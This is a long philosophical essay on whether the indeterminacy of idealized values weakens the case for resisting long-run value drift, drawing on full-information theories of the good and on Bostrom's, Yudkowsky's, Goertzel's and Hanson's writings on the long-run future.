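# Does the indeterminacy of idealized values weaken the case for resisting long-run value drift?

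## The argument and the terms it uses

Value drift occurs when the values of a population and its successors change through something other than reasoning the earlier population would endorse. Philosophers, economists and people who study the long-run future disagree about whether anyone should try to prevent it. One argument against prevention is that it may be unclear what "our values" refers to. If careful reflection could lead a person, or a whole generation, to many different final values, and nothing singles out one of them, then it is hard to say what an effort to preserve our values would preserve.

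Muncie, Indiana, provides a modest example of values changing between generations. In 1924 the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd, who wrote about the city under the name Middletown, asked 141 mothers there which three of fifteen qualities mattered most in training a child. The list included strict obedience, loyalty to the church, tolerance and curiosity. Another team put the same question to 333 women in 1978. Alwin (1988), in *From obedience to autonomy changes in traits desired in children, 1924-1978*, compared the answers and found that preferences had moved from obedience to adults and institutions towards the autonomy of the child. The 1924 sample may fall short of modern standards, as Alwin (1988) concedes in *Historical Changes in Parental Orientations to Children*, but several other surveys showed the same movement. It did not continue indefinitely. According to a summary on The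 Society Pages, a sociology site, Nomaguchi and Milkie studied American survey answers from 1986 to 2018 and found that the number of adults who ranked thinking for oneself first fell by about 10%, while the number who ranked hard work first more than doubled. They suspect that growing economic insecurity was the cause.

If a mother of 1924 objected that the women of 1978 care too little about obedience, they could answer that she cared too much. She would have a stronger objection if she could say that they had made a mistake, or that she would still prefer obedience after learning everything they know. Some of her preference probably rests on factual beliefs, for instance that obedient children find and keep work. Ordinary decision theory separates such beliefs, which are expected to change with learning, from values. The economist Robin Hanson starts from this division in a talk on the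 Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* page. If she wanted obedience only as a means to her children's security, and the world came to reward independence, then the later mothers changed the means and kept her end. If she wanted obedience for its own sake, and changed circumstances weakened that value without persuading anyone, the change was drift. Alwin interprets the trend as families' response to social, economic and demographic change, which leaves both possibilities open. Calling a change "drift" therefore involves a judgment about which reasoning the earlier population would have endorsed.

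The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a larger case, the ancient Greeks and slavery, in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. On a traditional account, someone could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong and win his agreement. If Aristotle had stopped later people from abolishing slavery, he would therefore have been wrong by his own standards. Hanson instead thinks that competition, accident and economic change moved human values, and that reasoning had little to do with it. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be on reflection.

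Carlsmith also argues that our being glad the Greeks did not fix our values does not settle whether they should have, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. Beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be equally glad that we had not interfered with their values. The better test is whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they left our values alone.

### What "on reflection" means

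An *idealization* is a process, such as learning more, reflecting or removing errors, that turns someone's present attitudes into the values they would hold on reflection. Those values are the person's *idealized values*, which some writers call "extrapolated values". *Descendant values* are the values that later people, or other successors such as AI systems, hold after drift.

Hypnosis would also change what the Muncie mother wants, but nobody would treat the result as a reading of her values. An *admissible idealization* is one that nothing about the person or the world rules out as a fair reading. Suppose that in one such process she first sees the harm that came to reckless adolescents and later meets adults who never learned to decide for themselves, and in another the order is reversed. If she ends up with different values, there is *path dependence*, meaning that the endpoint depends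 on the order or accidents of the steps. *Convergence* occurs when different processes, or the idealizations of different people, end in nearly the same values.

*Indeterminacy* means there is no fact about which admissible idealization is right, so no inquiry could settle the question. It differs from *uncertainty*, where there is such a fact but we do not know it. Path dependence does not by itself show that her idealized values are indeterminate, since one of the two orders might be the right one.

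A parent who wonders whether a small child is short-sighted is uncertain, and an optician can settle the matter. The question of whether to teach the child to share may involve indeterminacy instead. Carlsmith imagines a parent who worries that the child might be a follower of Ayn Rand "at heart" (the novelist praised self-interest) and would despise such virtues on reflection. He answers that the child is plausibly not yet anything fixed at heart. The parent could wait twenty years and ask, but the grown child's answer would partly reflect the upbringing that the parent was trying to choose. Carlsmith thinks that adults also remain unfixed in this way, at least to some extent.

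Someone who is uncertain about idealized values can assign probabilities and pay for research, but if those values are indeterminate, there is no right answer to assign a probability to, and more research will not produce one.

*Lock-in* is a state in which the values that govern the future can no longer change. The LessWrong post *What is lock-in* collects several other definitions. Stafforini and Vandermerwe count any property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel describes a narrower condition, a single decision-making agency with stable values at the highest level of world order. Lock-in is different from successfully resisting drift. Drifted values can become permanent too, and Carlsmith points out that someone can try to keep the future from becoming worthless by present standards while leaving room for moral progress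 that present people would endorse.

### The argument in five steps

The numbered argument below is a reconstruction, and no single text contains all of it. It combines a claim made by opponents of drift with a doubt about idealization that philosophers developed between 1979 and 2005.

1. The reason to resist drift is that the drifted future is worse by our values.
2. "Our values" must mean our idealized values, since our present attitudes are confused and partly mistaken.
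3. There is no determinate idealization: several are admissible, they lead to different values, and no fact makes one of them right.
4. So there is no fact that preserving our values is better than letting them drift.
5. So preservation has no privileged claim over the values our descendants come to hold.

Vladimir Nesov stated step 1 bluntly in *Value Deathism*, a LessWrong post. He argued that if the values of future agents change, however gradually, the future will not be optimized according to our values and will be worse than it could have been. Replies to the post show why step 2 looks necessary. One reader observed that earlier generations disapproved of lending at interest and would probably have changed their minds had they seen how well loans work in a modern economy. Preserving their disapproval would have preserved a factual error. Another reader asked whether "our" values were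 those of modern, educated Westerners or some core that all human civilizations share. Idealization is meant to remove such errors and perhaps to find that core.

Step 3 holds only if admissible idealizations end in different places and nothing singles one of them out. To support the first claim, Carlsmith borrows an argument that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes about machines. False beliefs lead to failed predictions, which push a reasoner towards true ones. Ultimate goals are not corrected in this way, and many different sets of goals are stable under reflection. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI system's goals could settle almost anywhere. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument fails to apply to humans, who also start with conflicting motives and resolve them in ways that depend on small details. The argument makes divergence plausible but doesn't establish how large it is.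 People have similar bodies and genes and share much of their upbringing, and nobody has shown how far this narrows the range of endpoints.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. Let P be the future in which our values survive and D the drifted future, and let Vᵢ(P) and Vᵢ(D) be their worth according to admissible idealization i. A natural rule is that P is determinately better than D when Vᵢ(P) > Vᵢ(D) for every admissible i. Step 3 implies only that the idealizations differ somewhere, whereas step 4 requires them to differ about this pair, with at least one ranking P above D and at least one not. Suppose one idealization of the Muncie mother gives most weight to family loyalty and another to independent judgement. They may well disagree about the attitudes of 1978, but both would still reject a future in which nobody cared what happened to children. So step 4 could hold for the drift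 that took place in Muncie and fail for a more drastic one.

Step 5 follows from step 4 only if there is no other reason to preserve values, so step 1 has to be read as giving the only reason. Even then, the argument would show only that no fact makes preservation better than drift, not that drift is better. To conclude that we should defer to our descendants, we need a further premise, perhaps that they will be the ones living with the results, or that controlling other people's values is objectionable in itself.

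### How much the argument could establish

The strongest conclusion, that there is no reason to resist drift, requires step 4 to hold for every drift that could occur, including one that ends with beings who want as much suffering as possible. Under some admissible idealization of present people, that future would have to be no worse than one shaped by their own values. A defender could reply that reflection is so unconstrained that even this endpoint is admissible, but then the word "admissible" would exclude very little.

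A more cautious conclusion is that the reason to resist drift is weaker than its supporters believe. "Weaker" could mean that the reason applies only to drift that every admissible idealization condemns, or that it applies widely but counts for less. The second meaning is harder to make precise. Someone who is uncertain whether reflection favours preservation, and puts the odds at three to one that it does, could discount the reason accordingly. But if the matter is indeterminate, a count of three idealizations in favour and one against does not give odds, and anyone who relies on that count must explain what it measures.

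The reason might also remain strong but support something other than preservation. People who cannot say what their idealized values are might still have grounds to prevent any set of values, including their own, from becoming permanent.

The main replies part company with the argument at different steps:

- Some philosophers hold that people can have reason to preserve what they now value without first idealizing it. They reject step 2, or they reject the suggestion in step 1 that a worse future is the only ground for resistance.
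- Others expect convergence and so deny step 3. Carlsmith calls robust convergence among human beings a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Someone could also deny step 3 while granting divergence, by arguing that one method of idealization has a special claim to be right.
- A third reply grants step 3 and denies step 4. It appeals to the *region of agreement*, the set of futures that every admissible idealization finds acceptable, and holds that drift shrinks it.
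- A fourth can accept all the steps up to 4 and dispute what people should do next. It appeals to *option value*, the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open. On this view indeterminacy is a reason to avoid lock-in, which may or may not involve preserving present values.

Hanson's own case against assuming that present values should govern the future relies mainly on how values have changed in the past, so it does not need all five steps.

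### The same dispute for a moral realist

A moral realist holds that values can be correct independently of anyone's attitudes. For a realist, a drifted future is worse because its values are further from the correct ones, so step 2 no longer sets the standard. If reflective people reach different values, at least some of them are mistaken. The indeterminacy in step 3 mostly becomes uncertainty about which values are correct, although a realist may allow that the moral truth leaves some comparisons unsettled.

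The challenge then becomes that we do not know that our values are closer to the truth than our descendants' will be, so we have no standing to prefer ours. Its strength depends on what drives the change in values. If competition and accident drive it, as Hanson believes, a realist has little reason to expect drift to lead towards the truth. But our own values came out of the same history, so this also gives us less reason to be confident in them.

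Realism also affects what it means to pass values on. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis compared a teacher who believes in an objective moral order to a grown bird teaching young birds to fly, and a teacher who does not to a poultry-keeper who shapes birds for purposes they know nothing of. Carlsmith objects that influencing later values need not be tyranny. Causing one person to exist instead of another is different from changing an existing person's mind against their wishes, and most of our influence on distant generations is of the first kind. He concedes to Lewis that people who reject realism have trouble saying how moral teaching differs from conditioning. A realist can more easily explain what the mother and daughter in Muncie disagree about, since at least one of them may be wrong about obedience and an argument between them could show which.

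## Philosophers doubt that full information fixes one set of values, 1979 to 2005

According to step 3 of the argument, several idealizations are admissible and nothing singles out one of them as right. The main support for this step comes from a debate about a narrower subject, what is good for a single person. People often want things that would disappoint them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. People can also fail to want things they would love, such as pineapple if they have never tasted it. Philosophers who think that a person's good depends on her own desires have therefore mostly turned to the desires she would have if she knew more. These views are usually called full-information theories.

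### Three definitions

Richard Brandt gave a detailed version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He counts a desire as rational if it would survive, or arise from, "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings to mind the relevant information available to her, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. He takes her good to be whatever she would then desire. Suppose a woman hoards money because she grew up poor. Her desire is irrational if dwelling on her present security would remove it, but rational, whatever its origin, if it would survive repeated review of the facts.

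Brandt uses "available information" to mean roughly the science and public evidence of the person's own day. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the dispute that the writer gwern posted on LessWrong, reports Don Loeb's complaint that this restriction makes a person's good implausibly relative. The complaint matters for drift between generations because the Muncie mother of 1924 would have one set of rational desires given the child psychology of her own time, and perhaps another given the child psychology of 1978.

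Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) separates the person who judges from the person whose good is in question. A is the actual person, and A⁺ is the same person with full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and no errors of reasoning. Something is good for A if A⁺ would want A to want it, supposing A⁺ were about to take A's place. Without this separation, a guidebook would not count as good for A, because A⁺ already knows the city and would not want one for herself. But A⁺ would want the uninformed A to have one. Railton's *Moral Realism*, from the same year, describes Lonnie, a sick traveller who longs for milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated, and a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

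In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989) each address the wider question of whether value itself is a matter of the attitudes people would take under suitable conditions. David Lewis argues that something of the right kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis (1999) repeats this definition in the summary to a reprint, *Dispositional theories of value*. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes does not value smoking. The ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Lewis requires less than Railton because, as Sobel notes, the person must imagine the thing with perfect accuracy but need not know every truth.

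The definitions can give different answers for the same woman. The Muncie mother might still want obedient children after any amount of exposure to the science of 1924, so her wish would pass Brandt's test, but a version of her who knew everything would not want her to keep it. This difference alone does not establish step 3, because one of the definitions could be correct. Later objections are more threatening because they cast doubt on whether even one definition gives a single answer.

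### Velleman on vividness

David Velleman raised the problem in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). Brandt wants the person to represent the facts in an ideally vivid way. But a fact always comes to mind in some form, such as a sentence, a picture or a story, and Velleman argues that different forms can move the same person differently. A mother deciding how strict to be could learn what happens to children with lenient parents from a table of figures, or from the letters of a grown son who blames his parents for his time in prison. Both might be accurate, and the requirement of vividness doesn't determine which one she should represent vividly.

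Even if a defender of Brandt allowed the person to have the facts in every form, she would still receive them in some order and proportion, and it is hard to say which proportion would be neutral. Unless there is a correct way to present facts, Brandt's procedure yields several sets of desires that all qualify as rational. This is the kind of indeterminacy that step 3 needs. The argument does not show how much these sets differ. The differences may be small, because a striking story often loses its effect with repetition, and Brandt's procedure involves a great deal of repetition.

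### Sobel on living every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, was harsher, calling the approach "unworkable". He starts from the idea that people can learn some things only by living through them. A complete description of a devout life may still leave out what it is like for the believer. A fully informed person would then need first-hand acquaintance with all the lives open to her in order to rank them, but having some experiences makes others impossible. In an example Sobel later recalled, someone who has had many kisses can no longer experience a first kiss as a person who has never kissed anybody would. The same problem applies to whole lives. An Amish woman who doesn't know what else society offers leads a different life from a visitor who tries Amish ways while knowing the alternatives.

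One repair is to have the person live the lives in series. This fails if she remembers the earlier ones, because she then enters each new life as a visitor and doesn't experience the Amish life as the Amish woman does. The other repair gives her amnesia, so that she lives each life without remembering the others and recovers all the memories together at the end. This keeps her earlier lives from affecting how she experiences later ones, but it leaves her with verdicts from many different points in many lives. At the end of a devout life she may have ranked devotion above adventure, and at the end of an adventurous one the reverse. The theory supplies no method for combining these verdicts. Sobel adds that she might be driven mad by the choice, or might come to find her actual self so limited that she wished her dead, but *Against utilitarianism* dismisses these suggestions as anthropomorphism.

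The two repairs fail in ways that affect the argument about drift differently. If memory always spoils the series, no possible person has the fully informed viewpoint, and the theory is incoherent. That damages step 2, because "our values" could not then mean the values such a person would have. It doesn't supply step 3, which requires several admissible idealizations rather than none. The amnesia case does supply step 3, at least for the lives on which the recovered verdicts conflict. The possibility that the informed person would despise the actual one raises a separate question of whether her verdict should carry any authority.

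Some philosophers deny that the person needs to live the lives in order to assess them. According to gwern's summary, Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 dissertation that ordinary factual knowledge would be enough, since knowing what something is like adds little that bears on its worth. This seems doubtful for a choice such as whether to enter a monastery, where much of what the person wants to know is how the life would feel.

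Gwern prefers the reply that Sobel asks for a judge who never errs, which no moral theory can provide. For example, a utilitarian facing a bomb that explodes if some computer program halts could not always work out what to do. But a judge can err only if there is a right answer. On a full-information theory, the informed person's verdict is what makes an answer right, so when her verdicts conflict, there is no further standard by which one of them is wrong. Allowing the judge to err therefore helps with incomplete knowledge but does not reduce the indeterminacy.

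Two readers who commented on *Against utilitarianism* limit the objection's reach more effectively. One suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend life A and others recommend life B, the two lives are incomparable. On this view, a theory of well-being need not rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness need not classify every head. The other reader imagines Alice, who spends her single day of life reading a good book, and Bob, who spends his under attack from angry baboons. We can prefer Alice's day without a complete theory. So Sobel's amnesia case can establish step 3 for some pairs of lives while step 4 remains false for many others.

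### Rosati on the authority of the adviser

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) makes two objections to full-information theories, which a review by Norlin (1995) distinguishes. Rosati first grants that a fully informed "Ideal Advisor" could exist and asks why the actual person should listen. To understand how the person hurts her friends by pointing out their faults, the advisor must be able to empathize with them. The person herself may lack that capacity, and the advisor's concern for her friends may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself recommends the chocolate pie.

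If this is right, the adviser's verdict lacks authority even when it is fully determinate. The objection therefore bears on step 2 and gives no support to step 3. It would still trouble a defender of preservation, because the fact that something is "worse by the values we would have on full information" might give present people no reason to act. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include her ideals of what kind of person to be. A tactless woman who would like to be a better friend already has a motive the adviser can appeal to, though a woman without that wish remains a problem for the theory.

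Rosati then argues that the adviser could not exist. A person choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle, whereas choosing between peach and licorice ice cream leaves her tastes unchanged. A normal person can appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference. Like Sobel's objection to living the lives in series, this is a charge of incoherence. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

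He also suggests that the theory could avoid the objection by asking only that a person know as much as she is capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept that. But a person who cannot take in everything may be able to take in different large parts of it. A woman might be capable of thoroughly understanding the sympathetic life or the obtuse life, but not both together. The weaker condition would then permit two idealizations of her, where the stronger one permitted none. In this way, an objection that began as a charge of incoherence can end up supporting step 3, although neither Rosati nor Norlin draws that conclusion.

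### Would fully rational people agree?

Norlin warns against assuming that everyone with full information would see things the same way, since someone can hold that they would still want different things. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that they would not. For Smith, saying that there is a reason to do something in certain circumstances means that all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes revising her desires to make them more coherent and unified.

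Smith's argument rests partly on what we mean when we talk about reasons. When two people argue over what there is reason to do, they treat each other as disagreeing, which would make little sense if each were only reporting what a better-informed version of herself would want. This may show that people presuppose convergence, but they could be mistaken. In his contribution to the 1989 symposium with Lewis and Johnston, Smith had already allowed that someone can analyse moral judgements correctly in terms of dispositions and still hold that none of them is true. On his 1994 view, if fully rational people would not converge, there are no reasons of the kind we thought we were discussing.

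His evidence that they would converge is historical. Moral argument has sometimes produced wide agreement, as it did about slavery, and the attempt to reason systematically about morality is fairly young. The example is weaker than it looks if Hanson is right that economic change did most of the work in changing opinion about slavery. Even where argument did the work, it did so among people who shared a good deal already. Sobel published a direct challenge in 1999, *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*

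Convergence as strong as Smith's would refute step 3. It would also make the idealized values of the 1924 mother and her descendants coincide. Harmful drift would then be a mistake by their reflective standards as well as hers, and nobody would have to decide whose values take precedence.

Lewis was less hopeful. If "we" in his definition covers everyone, a value is something that all of us would be disposed to value. But he describes a speaker who begins with a claim about all mankind and, as exceptions turn up, falls back to most people, then to the two people in the conversation, and finally to himself. He allows that perhaps nothing perfectly deserves the name "value", and that we may have to settle for things that deserve it imperfectly. In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) describes nonconvergence as a recurring problem for theories of this type.

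Lewis also says that the theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values had our dispositions been different, "but it comes too close for comfort". He considered tying the definition to the dispositions people actually have, but thought this made the worry harder to express without removing it. Someone who opposes drift can likewise define "our values" by the dispositions of people now living. Descendants can then define the phrase by their own dispositions, and the definition gives neither group a reason to defer to the other.

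### Enoch asks why anyone should idealize

On all these theories, a person's improved desires matter more than the ones she has. David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks what entitles a subjectivist, someone who thinks that a person's desires make things good for her, to assume this. Enoch compares the idealized person to a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to check the battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no defect, because whatever the watch showed would be correct. If desires likewise make things good, rather than detecting goodness that was already there, Enoch sees no reason to improve them first.

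Enoch also considers the justification that idealized desires match our judgements about particular cases better than actual desires do. He grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many theories could be built to fit the cases, so a theory needs some further reason in its favour. Another justification is that people do try to inform themselves before deciding what is good for them. Enoch thinks the best explanation of this practice is that people believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value to discover. He exempts subjectivists who openly propose to revise our ordinary understanding of value, and Sobel points out that this exemption covers several leading subjectivists, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis.

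Adrian Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* finds a similar choice within Brandt's theory. On a "democratic" reading, any desire that survives cognitive psychotherapy is rational because it survives. On an "elite" reading, a desire survives only because the person recognizes that it was already rational. The elite reading gives the procedure an obvious purpose, but it requires an independent standard of rational desire, which a thoroughgoing subjectivist cannot accept.

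Enoch's challenge bears first on step 2. If subjectivists have no reason to move from actual desires to idealized ones, then "our values" might as well mean the values we actually have, confusions included. The challenge also bears on step 3 for anyone who keeps idealizing. Sobel quotes Arthur Ripstein's argument that, because many idealizations are possible, nobody can choose between them without looking at their results, and that this requires a standard independent of them all. Anyone who rejects such a standard needs another basis for saying that some idealizations are better than others.

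Sobel, in his answer to Enoch, tries to find a reason to idealize in the object of desire. Someone who wants an option because she misunderstands it wants, in a sense, something other than that option. She needs information so that she can see accurately what she is choosing. A careful ice cream taster cleans her palate and varies the order of the flavours for the same reason, and she needs no prior view about which flavour she ought to like best. This is a good reason to idealize, and it would exclude many procedures, including hypnosis. Enoch was not satisfied and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

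The answer also has a limit, which Sobel acknowledges. It justifies an idealization only to the extent that the idealization can provide an accurate forecast of what the options are like, and his 1994 article had argued that no one could have such a forecast of every life at once. The justification is nearly complete for choosing ice cream, but it fails for choices between lives that would form different characters, which are roughly the choices where people most want guidance.

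### From one person to a civilization

Brandt and Railton were writing about what is good for a single person, so their theories do not extend directly to value drift. On either theory, what is good for people living in 2500 depends on what those people would want if they were better informed, not on what people alive now want. Someone who says that a drifted future is worse by our values therefore cannot mean that it is worse for the people in it. Sobel believes that his points about well-being also apply to reasons for action, and he notes that informed desires can reach beyond a person's own good, as they do in deliberate self-sacrifice. Wishes about the distant future usually reach beyond a person's own good too. Carlsmith took up these objections again in 2021 and applied them to everything a person values.

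A civilization's values can also be idealized in more ways than one person's, because it has many members. One could idealize each person separately and then combine the results, or let everyone deliberate together and idealize the group, and the outcomes might differ. Either procedure first requires an answer to Lewis's question about who "we" are. But if the accidents of presentation that worried Velleman push people in unrelated directions, some of their effects will cancel out across millions of people, though not if everyone learns from the same books in the same order.

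The problem of acquaintance is worse for long-run value drift. An adviser can know what a drifted future is like from the inside only by living in it with its inhabitants' values, and after that she may no longer speak for us. Without that experience, she may be rejecting something she does not understand. The ice cream taster can rinse her mouth and try the next flavour, but a civilization cannot drift for five centuries and then come back to choose.

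But the comparisons that Sobel and Rosati found difficult were between lives that a reasonable person might want, such as a devout life and an adventurous one. Some drifted futures would be like this, hard to compare with ours because a reasonable person might want either. Others would be more like Bob's day with the baboons, and an adviser could reject those without living through them.

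## The first case for resisting drift and the first replies, 2004 to 2010

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two futures that an adviser could probably reject without living through them. Both assume that people learn to copy human minds onto computers, which Bostrom calls uploading. In one, uploaded minds save effort by hiring specialized software for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for decisions about their own lives. More efficient competitors displace any mind that insists on doing these things itself. The economy could end up full of intricate and capable structures, none of them conscious. In the other future, the workers are still conscious, but competition has left them only drab, repetitive labour "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

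Either outcome could happen without anyone choosing it. People enjoy jokes, dancing and friendship partly because such tastes were useful to their ancestors, and Bostrom sees no guarantee that these tastes will stay useful. Selection has not yet caught up with modern conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks, but few men do. Slow human reproduction is part of the reason for this lag, but an uploaded mind could copy itself and its preferences almost instantly, and a population of such minds might double in days.

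Bostrom calls minds that keep their consciousness and their hobbies "eudaemonic". He thinks the outcome would be a disaster even if some of them survived as a dwindling minority, because their competitors would use up resources that could have supported better lives. He also denies that the winners would deserve to win, since a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than mammals without that being a good result.

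Bostrom's remedy is to change which traits selection favors. A government could, for instance, tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds. But a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that didn't, and selection would resume among countries. He concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. This might be a democratic world government or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code.

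Bostrom wants to undermine the assumption that evolution will keep improving things, but he does not predict either future. He concedes that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, so using one to prevent drift might cause lock-in.

Indeterminacy barely weakens Bostrom's diagnosis, since it is hard to think of an admissible idealization of present people that would welcome a world with nobody conscious in it. It weakens his remedy more, because officials who subsidize eudaemonic minds need to know which minds qualify. His examples of worthwhile activities range from sex and sport to philosophy, and different idealizations could rank these very differently.

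In a footnote, Bostrom suggests a way to avoid choosing between idealizations. Someone about to alter her own mind could sign a "safety pact" authorizing a trusted agent, perhaps a copy of herself, to undo any change she would not have approved of beforehand. He thinks such pacts would be worth comparing with Lewis's dispositional theory of value. The pact gives authority to the earlier self as she actually was, so a cautious copy might also undo an improvement that she could not yet appreciate.

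### Why losing one value might be enough

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky 2009) makes the stronger claim that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morals and "metamorals", roughly the standards by which people revise their morals. Yudkowsky imagines that a mind with nearly every human value but no boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery or friendship, but did not care whether the discovery or friendship was real, would fill the future with illusions. He claims that more than one such omission could make the future nearly worthless, but not that every one would.

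He also answers people who would happily leave the future to beings unlike us. He has no objection to strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures, but he expects such a future only if their values descend from human ones. Changing our morals for the better requires a criterion of improvement, and he thinks this criterion exists only in human brains. If drift destroyed it, no remaining being would want to restore it.

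In each of Yudkowsky's examples, a single mind completely lacks one value and has the power to reshape the universe according to the others. In Muncie, mothers came to care less about obedience and more about autonomy, but they didn't stop valuing obedience entirely, and no single mother could remake the city. So the argument applies best to a very powerful AI system or a singleton, and much less clearly to slow change among many people who limit one another's influence.

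The argument may also prove more than Yudkowsky wants. If small differences in values matter this much, they might matter between human beings too, as Carlsmith later argued. They might even matter between two admissible idealizations of the same person, so that a future built for one could be nearly worthless by the standards of the other.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had already considered what to do if reflection gives no single answer. He proposed that an extremely powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished they were. He begins with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his "volition".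 Volition is harder to work out for larger questions. If Fred is a hunter-gatherer asked how to design an AI, he needs years of education before he can answer, and the different people he might become would probably write different programs.

Yudkowsky defines three quantities that describe how an extrapolation can go wrong:

- *Spread* is the extent to which the extrapolated volition is unpredictable. A person might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
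- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. A person might not want the banana if he got one, and complain indignantly if he didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person's present self. At short distance he would readily agree. At medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

Spread covers both uncertainty and something close to indeterminacy. Yudkowsky lists three sources of it: unknown facts, calculations too hard to carry out, and quantum randomness. The first two involve answers that nobody has found, but he says the third may have no definite answer even in principle. An AI system that measured only spread would treat all three alike.

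But spread describes the variation within one method of extrapolation, and admissible idealizations can also differ in method. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different final definitions, each best by its own criterion. His response is "okay. Whatever", provided people end up in a nice place to live. He adds that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might affect which outcome humanity gets. So the best-known proposal for using idealized values already allowed for something very like step 3 in 2004, and its author did not think this ruined the proposal.

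To handle disagreement, the proposal lets the AI act only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A clear, strong preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this is not a majority vote. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

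He gives some reasons to expect agreement. Better information would settle disputes that rest on factual mistakes. Hatreds between hostile groups tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. A critic replies in the LessWrong post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* that coherence becomes harder the further one extrapolates, because people's ideals for themselves diverge more than their everyday wishes do. One response to the post was that it might be better to combine people's wishes before extrapolating. Nobody can run either procedure, so the amount of agreement remains a guess. Arbital's later summary of the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives not wanting to be turned into paperclips as a very modest example of something nearly everyone might agree on.

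### What the rule implies when little coheres

Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything in this sense. The programmers could then try a few other plausible definitions of wanting, but they should not keep searching until they find one they like. If those also fail, the AI should shut down visibly and safely.

He wrote the rule for an AI system, so applying it to value drift takes some interpretation. Suppose a world government followed the rule. It would need wide agreement to hold people's values roughly where they are, because that means steering history into a narrow range of futures. It would need much less agreement to block one terrible outcome, such as Bostrom's world without consciousness. As agreement declined, the government would lose permission to preserve present values well before it lost permission to prevent catastrophes.

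If there were no agreement even about catastrophes, the government would do nothing. This is a safe way for an AI system to fail if it has not yet acted, because it leaves the world as it was. It is less safe as a policy on drift, since competition between people, companies and countries would keep changing values. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to leave options open where humanity's course is still undecided. But selection can close options without anyone deciding to, and a government would need enough agreement to justify intervening to stop this.

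Yudkowsky partly withdrew the rule in the same document. He came to worry that requiring so much agreement would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt, and he reclassified the rule as one that people might or might not choose to keep. He was also wary of giving people in the present a veto over the future. Much about the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800, and he thought that something about even a very good future was guaranteed to horrify us. Our horror would therefore be weak evidence of harmful drift.

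### Goertzel, Hanson and Nesov

In October 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Singularity Institute had published Yudkowsky's proposal, and Goertzel had once held the title of director of research there. He doubted that human value is fragile. He called it "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and wrote that it has changed throughout history, already takes many forms, and will probably keep changing alongside AI. He also thought Yudkowsky's extrapolation was infeasible.

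Goertzel also called human value "fairly robust", which is hard to assess without knowing what has to survive. If human value includes whatever our successors care about, it is robust by definition. If he means that some concerns have lasted through every change so far, he needs to say which ones, and why they would also survive the kind of competition Bostrom describes.

Hanson's (2010) prediction in *Goertzel on Friendly AI* was closer to Bostrom's. He thought uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce creatures whose values differ from ours and whose behaviour we would dislike. But he thought it "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to deviate from ours, as ours have from our ancestors'. He considered it riskier to try to set up a world government soon to prevent this.

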